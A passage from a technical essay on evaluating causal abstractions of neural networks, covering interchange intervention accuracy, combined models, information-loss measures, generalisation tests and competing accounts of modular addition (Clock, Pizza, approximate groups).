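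A second idle part could then cover 16 of the remaining formulas, those in which the second model's variable has the same value. This would bring the total to 75 per cent, the same as the first combination's coverage. The coverage figure therefore can't rule out that the parts DAS found are idle, though it doesn't show that they are. The 88 per cent result is better evidence because two idle parts couldn't reach it. The results at 0.8 show very little, since an idle part standing for X has an IIA of 75 per cent over all 64 formulas.

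The addition task is a harder test, because an idle part could cover only 10 per cent of the sums at full faithfulness, those in which P has the same value. Requiring a minimum share of informative swaps in each group, rather than just one, as the clique method did, would prevent the problem in both tasks.

### What a combined model costs

A combined model has a longer description than a single one because it has more variables and mechanisms and must also specify which model applies to each input. A rule such as "X is at most 3" would take only a few bits to state, but the procedure produces a list of inputs. Recording which of three models applies to each of the 1,000 sums takes up to 1,585 bits. For the 64 Boolean formulas, the list takes up to 101 bits, more than the 64 bits needed to write down all the answers. Measured by description length, a division without a simple rule can therefore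 cancel out much of what the causal models save.

A combined model also predicts less than its strength suggests, because it makes no usable prediction for swaps between groups. If the base is in the X + Y group and the source is in the X group, the source has no value for X + Y to copy. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness only within groups. If 56 Boolean formulas form two groups of 28, the model covers 88 per cent of the inputs but makes predictions for only 37.5 per cent of the pairs. A single model with the same coverage of inputs would make predictions for about 76 per cent of the pairs.

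Lower thresholds also let the procedure add bad inputs to a group until the group's average falls to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, about one input in ten can fail every swap with the rest of the group and still be counted as explained in the model's strength.

The division may also just fit exceptions. If three-quarters of the Boolean swaps succeeded at random, a thorough search would still typically find a group of about nine formulas in which every swap worked. With four models to choose from, four such groups could cover about half of the inputs at full faithfulness, and none would reveal anything about the network.

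### Finding a reason for the division

A division of inputs into groups is more convincing if someone can state what the inputs in a group have in common. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for groups in which at least 98 per cent of input pairs work in both directions, then examine how the inputs in these groups differ from the others.

In one experiment, GPT-2 small was fine-tuned to compute "(A and B) or C" and tested against a causal model with a single variable for the final answer. At one place in layer 7, the causal model's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was about 0.78. The inputs split into two groups, depending on whether "A and B" was true. When "A and B" is false, the answer is the same as C, so a part of the network that holds only C looks as if it holds the answer. If A, B and C are each true half the time, a part that holds exactly C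 would have an IIA of about 0.81, close to the observed score.

The right response to this division is to add a variable. A model with separate variables for C and for "A and B" covers all the inputs, needs no list of groups, and explains why the simpler model failed. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis for "A and B" and found that this variable split further into A and B.

In another case, the division reflected a limit on where the causal model applies. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The causal model had one variable, the position of the relevant statement. Swaps worked in both directions for only 24 per cent of input pairs, but the causal model was accurate for the first three positions and the last one, and poor for the six in between. A rule based on position alone selected a group of inputs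 with an IIA of 90 per cent. This rule is much shorter than a list of inputs, and it gives researchers a definite place to look for a second mechanism.

However, a group defined by a clear rule can still be uninformative. Li and colleagues also tested a subspace of Llama 3.1 8B that was supposed to hold the language spoken in a city. Its overall IIA was 14.3 per cent, but it was about 98 per cent when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. Swapping the language of two cities that share one should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would score as well on these pairs. The low score for swaps between languages matters more, and Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general.

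### Other ways to measure what a model loses

Strength counts inputs, so it doesn't measure what a model loses by merging values. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) uses four measures to compare a detailed causal model with a coarse one. Each measure is the distance between the probabilities obtained by two routes from the same intervention to the same kind of result.

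| Measure | Intervention described in | Result described in | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency | Detailed terms | Coarse terms | Making decisions that need only the coarse result |
| Interventional information loss | Detailed terms | Detailed terms | Replacing part of the detailed model with the coarse one |
| Interventional superresolution information loss | Coarse terms | Coarse terms | Checking coarse predictions against the detailed model |
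| Interventional superresolution consistency | Coarse terms | Detailed terms | Matching detailed outcomes to a coarse intervention |

The first measure is the closest to IIA, but it assigns no error to a model with only one possible state. For example, a coarse model that merges "yes" and "no" into "some answer" is always consistent with the network, because the network always gives some answer. Information loss reveals this problem by translating the result back into detailed terms. "Some answer" becomes a 50 per cent chance of "yes" and a 50 per cent chance of "no", while the network may be certain to output "yes". On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between these predictions is about 0.56.

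This translation spreads a coarse state's probability evenly over all the detailed states it covers. Zennaro and colleagues acknowledge that an even spread may make no physical sense. A neural network might never produce some of those detailed states, so it would often be better to base the spread on the states that occur on real inputs.

In an experiment with simulated data on smoking and health, the best coarse model depended on whether it was chosen for consistency or for low information loss. The model chosen for consistency gave non-smokers a 60.0 per cent chance of a certain health score, against 60.7 per cent in the detailed model. For the model chosen for low information loss, the figures were further apart, at 49.8 and 41.3 per cent.

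The ranking reversed when the researchers used the coarse result to predict car accidents in the detailed model. The true accident rate among smokers was 76.6 per cent. The model chosen for low information loss predicted 68.0 per cent, and the one chosen for consistency predicted 34.1 per cent. Neither did well for non-smokers, whose true rate was 67.9 per cent, but the model chosen for low information loss was again closer.

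The size of an error can matter too. IIA treats a sum that is off by 1 and a sum that is off by 10 as equally wrong. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, add two scores to the worst-case one described earlier: the average distance between predicted and actual results, and the probability that this distance exceeds a chosen limit. Both still take the worst result over all interventions. Beckers and colleagues point out that abstractions are often meant to leave out rare boundary cases. For example, people apply the gas law only to gases in equilibrium. A strict worst-case score would count such cases against the model.

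### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* covers a wider range of qualities, which it calls explanatory virtues. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation assigns to data already observed, and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to data obtained after the explanation was written. Precision measures how narrowly an explanation concentrates its predictions. A combined model that leaves half the inputs to the trivial model may be very accurate, but it isn't precise about the intermediate steps for those inputs.

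Another virtue is being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it increases

log( accuracy of E ) − complexity of E.

If accuracy and the amount the model claims are both measured in bits, the tradeoff works like description length. Moving one poorly fitting input to another group is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy by more bits than it takes to record the move.

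The paper also includes the philosopher Samuel Schindler's test for ad hoc additions, which people make only to rescue an explanation from awkward data. An addition is ad hoc if it accounts for that data but the rest of the explanation and background knowledge give no reason to expect it. "The network adds X and Y first" is not ad hoc, because GPT-2 reads X and Y before Z. "These 37 sums work differently" would be ad hoc unless the sums had something in common. The paper's formula for the test is less useful here. It subtracts the addition's probability given the explanation and background knowledge from its probability without them, so an arbitrary list that is equally unlikely either way scores zero, the same as an addition that isn't ad hoc.

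The framework is a useful checklist, but it doesn't combine the virtues into one score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important, but they let people weigh the virtues differently for different purposes. For accuracy and simplicity, they recommend looking for explanations that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in the other. The same approach works for faithfulness and strength.

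### Choosing from the trade-off curve

Researchers can plot each candidate with faithfulness on one axis and strength on the other, then discard any candidate if another is better on one axis and at least as good on the other. The remaining candidates form the trade-off curve. The figures in this table are invented, but they could describe one layer of the adding network.

| Candidate | Faithfulness | Strength | Description of the inputs covered |
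|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial model | 1.00 | 0% | None needed |
| X + Y on selected inputs | 1.00 | 40% | One rule |
| X + Y and X, divided by a rule | 0.95 | 70% | Two rules |
| X + Y and X, divided case by case | 0.95 | 74% | A list of 1,000 entries |
| X + Y on all inputs | 0.70 | 100% | None needed |
| Y + Z on all inputs | 0.55 | 100% | None needed |

The second candidate eliminates the trivial model, since it is just as faithful and covers more inputs. X + Y on all inputs eliminates Y + Z. On these two axes alone, the case-by-case division would also eliminate the division by a rule, even though it gains only four percentage points of strength and needs a long list to do so. Researchers should therefore discard a candidate only if the one that beats it is no more complicated, which leaves both divisions on the curve. A reader who wants an explanation would normally choose the rule.

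The accuracy a model needs depends on its intended use. Suppose that acting on a correct prediction gains one unit and acting on a wrong one loses c units. The model is worth using if its accuracy is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 0.8 when c is 4 and 0.95 when c is 19.

In this example, someone who wants a rough summary of the layer and can accept three errors in ten could use X + Y for all inputs. Someone who edits activations and needs 95 per cent accuracy should use the two-part model, and only for swaps within a group. Someone who can accept no errors can use only the model that covers 40 per cent of the inputs. That model's perfect score applies only to the swaps that researchers tested.

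As with the refusal monitor, researchers should set the threshold before looking at the curve. If a precise threshold is hard to justify, they can report the whole curve so that readers with other uses can choose their own.

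## Checking the chosen level of detail on new inputs and other networks

A causal model tends to score higher on the interchange interventions used to choose it than on new ones. Suppose researchers test 20 candidate models on 100 interventions, and each model would correctly predict the results of 80 per cent of all possible interventions. If the models' scores vary independently, the best candidate will typically get about 87 of the 100 right. On 100 new interventions, it will probably get about 80 right.

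Some kinds of detail are also useful only for the original inputs. If the network that adds numbers from 1 to 10 has to add numbers up to 20, a list that assigns each of the original 1,000 sums to one of two causal models doesn't predict which one fits a new sum, but a rule such as "X is at most 3" still does.

In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues argue that an explanation should cover more than the tested cases because we observe only a small sample of what a network does, we may train it further, and tasks are loosely defined. A benchmark for summarising texts, for example, doesn't include everything that counts as summarising.

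Their example is a child who does the same-or-different task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. Suppose the child also knows up arrows from down arrows. If the circuit with two comparisons is the right model of the child, the child should still succeed when arrows replace the faces, because only the inputs to B2 have changed. If the child fails, B2 at best represented whether two faces have the same expression.

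This prediction depends on the level of detail. A model whose only variable is the final answer doesn't show which steps the child could reuse for arrows, and a table of particular faces doesn't include arrows.

The model that best fits the tested cases may be the wrong one to apply to new cases. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match. A circuit with an exception for this pair fits the network perfectly, while the circuit without the exception doesn't. Geiger and colleagues suggest the circuit without the exception may still explain more, partly because simpler algorithms may be better at predicting new cases.

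### Predicting which answers will be wrong

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether causal variables located in a language model help predict when it will make mistakes. They mainly used Llama 3 8B Instruct and five tasks: indirect object identification, price tagging, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction to act as if it had unlearned a topic. They then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the currency or the language of the names, choosing changes that made the network less accurate.

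Their best method, counterfactual simulation, reuses the interchange intervention. Suppose a price-tagging prompt gives its prices in lira. The researcher takes the activations that represent a causal variable from this run and inserts them into runs on several dollar prompts that the network answers correctly. If the outputs match the causal model's predictions, the network has probably computed the variable correctly for the lira prompt too, so its answer to that prompt is more likely to be right.

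Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with the network's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using activations at the end of the prompt. The last three columns of the table give the chance that each method scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For confidence and counterfactual simulation, each row shows the better-performing version.

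| Change to the task | Network's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price tagging, different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect objects, names in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Recall of facts, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, irrelevant text added | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
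| Unlearned topic, instruction reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings and improved the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. The probe did better on ordinary price-tagging prompts, scoring 0.96 against 0.91, but its score fell to 0.63 when the currency changed. Someone who compared the methods only on ordinary prompts would therefore have chosen the probe.

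The experiment also shows a weakness of IIA. Parts of the network with a higher IIA were generally better at predicting mistakes, but not as IIA approached 1. Some parts in early layers had a high IIA and still predicted mistakes poorly on altered inputs. Huang and colleagues think the network computes these early variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. They suggest that if two locations for a variable have a similar IIA, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts mistakes.

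The same test could help choose between levels of detail, but Huang and colleagues took each causal model from earlier work and didn't compare it with coarser or finer ones. Their results on exam questions suggest that even a very coarse model can predict a network's mistakes fairly well. The questions cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law, so the causal model includes little more than the multiple-choice format. Counterfactual simulation with this model scored 0.79 at predicting mistakes on ordinary questions, slightly below the network's own confidence at 0.81. With irrelevant text added, it scored 0.81 and confidence scored 0.77.

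### Adding around a clock face

Researchers often want an explanation of one network to apply to others that do the same task. The best-studied example is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. If the modulus is 12, then 10 + 3 gives 1, as on a clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined small transformers trained to add with a modulus of 113. They found an algorithm based on rotation, which later papers call the Clock. With a modulus of 12, it adds 10 and 3 like this:

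1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30 degrees per step. This gives 300 and 90 degrees.
2. Combine the sines and cosines of the two angles to get the sine and cosine of their sum. The sum is 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and the answer 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

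With a modulus of 113, neighbouring answers would have almost the same score on one such circle. The network therefore uses five circles. Going from one number to the next moves 14 steps around the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps around the others. These step counts are called frequencies. If all five circles have equal weight, the right answer gets a total score of 5, while the answer one higher gets about −2.

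The evidence for this account is strong. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network performed at chance, and when they removed the other 95 per cent instead, it performed slightly better than the unaltered network. A formula with only the five frequencies accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then found a second algorithm in very similar networks. They used a modulus of 59 and compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention was fixed to weight all positions equally. The ordinary transformer seemed to use the Clock. The other also placed the numbers on circles but appeared to work with the midpoint between the two inputs, which lies inside the circle. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm.

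The table shows some midpoints for a modulus of 12 and a circle of radius 1.

| Numbers added | Answer | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 1 | 195° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | none | 0 |

The first three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, because 15 and 195 degrees are opposite directions. Each answer has its own line, so the network only needs to identify which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units. The Clock instead has to multiply, which attention can do.

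The last two rows show the Pizza's weakness. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, whatever they add up to. A modulus of 59 has no exact opposites, but near-opposites cause similar trouble. The Pizza network was right 32.8 per cent of the time with only one of its circles and 91.4 per cent with three. The Clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

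The two algorithms also produce different output scores. In the Pizza, each circle's score is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

A causal model whose variable holds only the sum treats 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 as the same case. That is enough to predict the answer, but not to predict that a Pizza circle supports the second answer much more weakly. (Even a model that covers both algorithms would not cover every solution. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task in Zhong and colleagues' main experiments had circular arrangements at all.)

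### A description that covers both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways to carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us split addition modulo a large number into several additions modulo smaller numbers.

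For example, 91 is 7 times 13. To add 48 and 53 with a modulus of 91, we can first use a modulus of 7, where they become 6 and 4 and add up to 3. With a modulus of 13, they become 9 and 1 and add up to 10. The answer is 10, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

This doesn't work for a prime modulus such as 59, which has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues therefore replace exact groups of numbers with approximate ones. Suppose a neuron's response to a number is a wave with frequency 11. With a modulus of 66, the neuron responds equally to all multiples of 6. With a modulus of 67, its response is 1 for 0, 0.996 for 6 and 0.98 for 12, so it still responds almost equally to numbers a few steps of 6 apart.

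Several approximate groups can together identify the answer. If the modulus is 67 and the answer is 10, neurons with frequency 11 most strongly support 65, 4, 10, 16 and 22. Neurons with frequency 8, for which similar numbers are 25 apart, most strongly support 27, 52, 10, 35 and 60. Only 10 is in both groups.

McCracken and colleagues tested this account on transformers with both kinds of attention and on plain networks without attention, with one to four layers. Simple waves described the first-layer neurons well, and replacing neurons with fitted waves often didn't reduce the network's accuracy. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. When the modulus was 66, networks of every design tended to use frequencies that give exact groups. This is better evidence for a link with the theorem than the waves alone.

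The account has less content than the word "universal" suggests. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron whose response is a wave fits their definition of an approximate group. Much of the evidence therefore shows that neurons respond in waves, which the Clock and the Pizza also assume. The abstract algorithm also doesn't predict weak scores for near-opposite numbers, because that prediction requires the Pizza's midpoint. It doesn't explain why one-layer networks without learned embeddings use far more frequencies than the other networks do, with the number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus.

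Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed the difference between the Clock and the Pizza at a finer level too, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They studied all the first-layer neurons with the same frequency as a group. In both kinds of transformer, including trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, the group's activity formed a disc of midpoints. The results for the two kinds of attention were also nearly the same across hundreds of further networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't arise naturally.

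This is strong evidence about the first layer. The two kinds of transformer could still differ in later steps, which could explain why the distance between the inputs affected their final scores so differently in the earlier experiments.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a group of networks whose first layer differs. These networks receive the two numbers side by side, without adding their representations first, and keep both numbers' positions on the circle. Their activity forms a torus, the surface of a ring, which can distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. The disc cannot distinguish them because it is a flattened version of the torus and loses some of the information.

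Whether these networks work in the same way therefore depends on the description:

| Description | Which networks it treats as alike |
|---|---|
| The answer is the remainder of the sum | All networks that solve the task |
| Several approximate groups identify the answer | Both kinds of transformer and plain networks |
| The first layer holds midpoints or both positions | Both kinds of transformer, but not networks that receive the numbers side by side |
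| The score depends on the distance between the inputs, or doesn't | Only networks with similar patterns of scores |

The choice of coordinates also affects how complicated a network's algorithm looks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on modular multiplication use only a few frequencies if we write each number as a power of a fixed base and relabel it by the exponent. Under the ordinary labels, the networks appeared to use nearly every frequency, so multiplication seemed to require a messier algorithm than addition. With a modulus of 7 and a base of 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The network multiplies by adding these exponents around a circle. Unlike a flexible alignment map, this relabelling comes from arithmetic, not from fitting the network, so it leaves little room for a spurious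 match.

### Comparing networks without interpreting them

In the modular addition studies, researchers first had to work out what each network does. Sun and Toneva propose a way to compare two networks without doing this. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their algorithm, called Congruity, estimates this as follows:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. The variants should share the original's interpretation.
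2. Take two variants of the first network and one of the second. Measure how well a linear function converts the activations of one variant into those of another.
3. Record whether the two variants of the first network are more alike than a pair with one variant from each network.
4. Repeat this many times, using each network in turn as the one with two variants.

If the networks share an interpretation, variants of the same network should be more alike than variants of different networks only about half of the time. The score is 1 in that case and falls to 0 if variants of the same network are always more alike. For example, if they are more alike in 180 of 200 comparisons, the score is 0.2.

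Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known interpretations, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They hand-wrote six transformers that solve it, four by sorting the list and two by counting, and made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same solution had high scores with one another. Different sorting solutions averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting ones. Someone might therefore group the four sorting solutions together to find out whether a network sorts, but should keep them apart to find out how it sorts.

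Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for indirect object identification. A comparison of the models on this task gave average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. This gives some reason to hope that an interpretation of a small Pythia model will also fit a larger one. But models in one family share much of their design and training, which could make their activations similar for other reasons. Two pairs from different families also had unexpectedly high scores.

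In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word or punctuation mark with how it identifies parts of speech. The score was 0.48 across all predictions. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, but no higher than the overall score for articles and prepositions. Researchers could use these results to identify which predictions a simple model of grammar might cover, but they would still have to build the model.

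Congruity also depends on how the researcher makes the variants. If the variants barely differ from the original, they will always resemble each other more than the other network, even if both networks share an interpretation. For the indirect object task, Sun and Toneva used earlier circuit studies to decide which components they could safely change, so their method still depended partly on interpretation. Equivalence also depends on the chosen level of abstraction, as they note, and the score doesn't determine which level to choose.

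### What to state before extending a claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recommend stating precisely the estimand (the quantity that would answer the question), the set of interventions that the claim concerns, and the set of explanations that the evidence can't distinguish.

For B1 in the same-or-different circuit, the interventions could be swaps of B1's two units between new inputs, and the estimand could be the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. The explanations that remain tied would include the two-value and three-value versions of B1. If researchers report only that "the network compares the first pair", readers can't tell whether the claim also covers arrows, other layers or the direction of a mismatch.

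Joshi and colleagues use refusals to show how claims can go beyond the evidence. If a layer's activations predict whether a chat model refuses, we know only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. Changing the activations and seeing the model refuse more or less often shows that the intervention works under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the layer contains the only refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals).

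The new inputs also have to separate properties that always occurred together in the old ones, such as being a doctor and being a man in the earlier translation example. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. A few sentences about female doctors are similarly a better test than a thousand more about male doctors.

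### When to refine, narrow or drop the model

Researchers should fix the causal model, the alignment and the required accuracy before looking at the new inputs, so that the test is fair. They should also check that enough of the new swaps are informative.

If the score falls on new inputs, the problem may be the alignment map rather than the causal model. Researchers can refit the same class of map on half of the new inputs and test it on the other half. If the score recovers, and the same procedure doesn't work on an untrained network, the steps in the causal model may be right even though the original map was too narrow. If no map of that class works, the causal model probably needs to change.

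Suppose a causal model of price tagging works when all amounts are in dollars but fails when the item's price is in cents and the bounds are in dollars. If the network still answers correctly, it must take the units into account somewhere, and the causal model leaves this out. Researchers should refine the model, for example by adding a variable for the converted price. They should also check that the new variable predicts the results of swaps they haven't yet used, because it may fit only the failures they have already seen.

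If the network also gets the mixed prompts wrong, adding a converted price to the model is unlikely to help. The original model may still describe how the network compares amounts in the same unit, so it makes sense to narrow the claim to same-unit prompts. The limit should be one people can recognise in advance, such as matching units.

A failure can also be a reason to remove detail. If swapping the lower bound still has the predicted effects on new prompts but swapping the upper bound doesn't, the Left Boundary model is safer than the one with both boundaries. Similarly, if the Clock describes one adding network but not another, its failure on the second isn't evidence against it in the first. Researchers can keep the Clock for the first network and use approximate groups to describe what the two have in common.

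Researchers should drop the model if its failures have no recognisable pattern, or if its score on informative swaps is no better than that of an idle part or an untrained network. They should also drop a variable that passes swaps only because the alignment map has joined unrelated directions, as in a parasite feature. A model that fails in these ways may still summarise the original results, but it gives no reason to expect the same steps on new inputs or in other networks.

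After any of these changes, the inputs that prompted the change have helped to choose the model, so the next test needs different ones.
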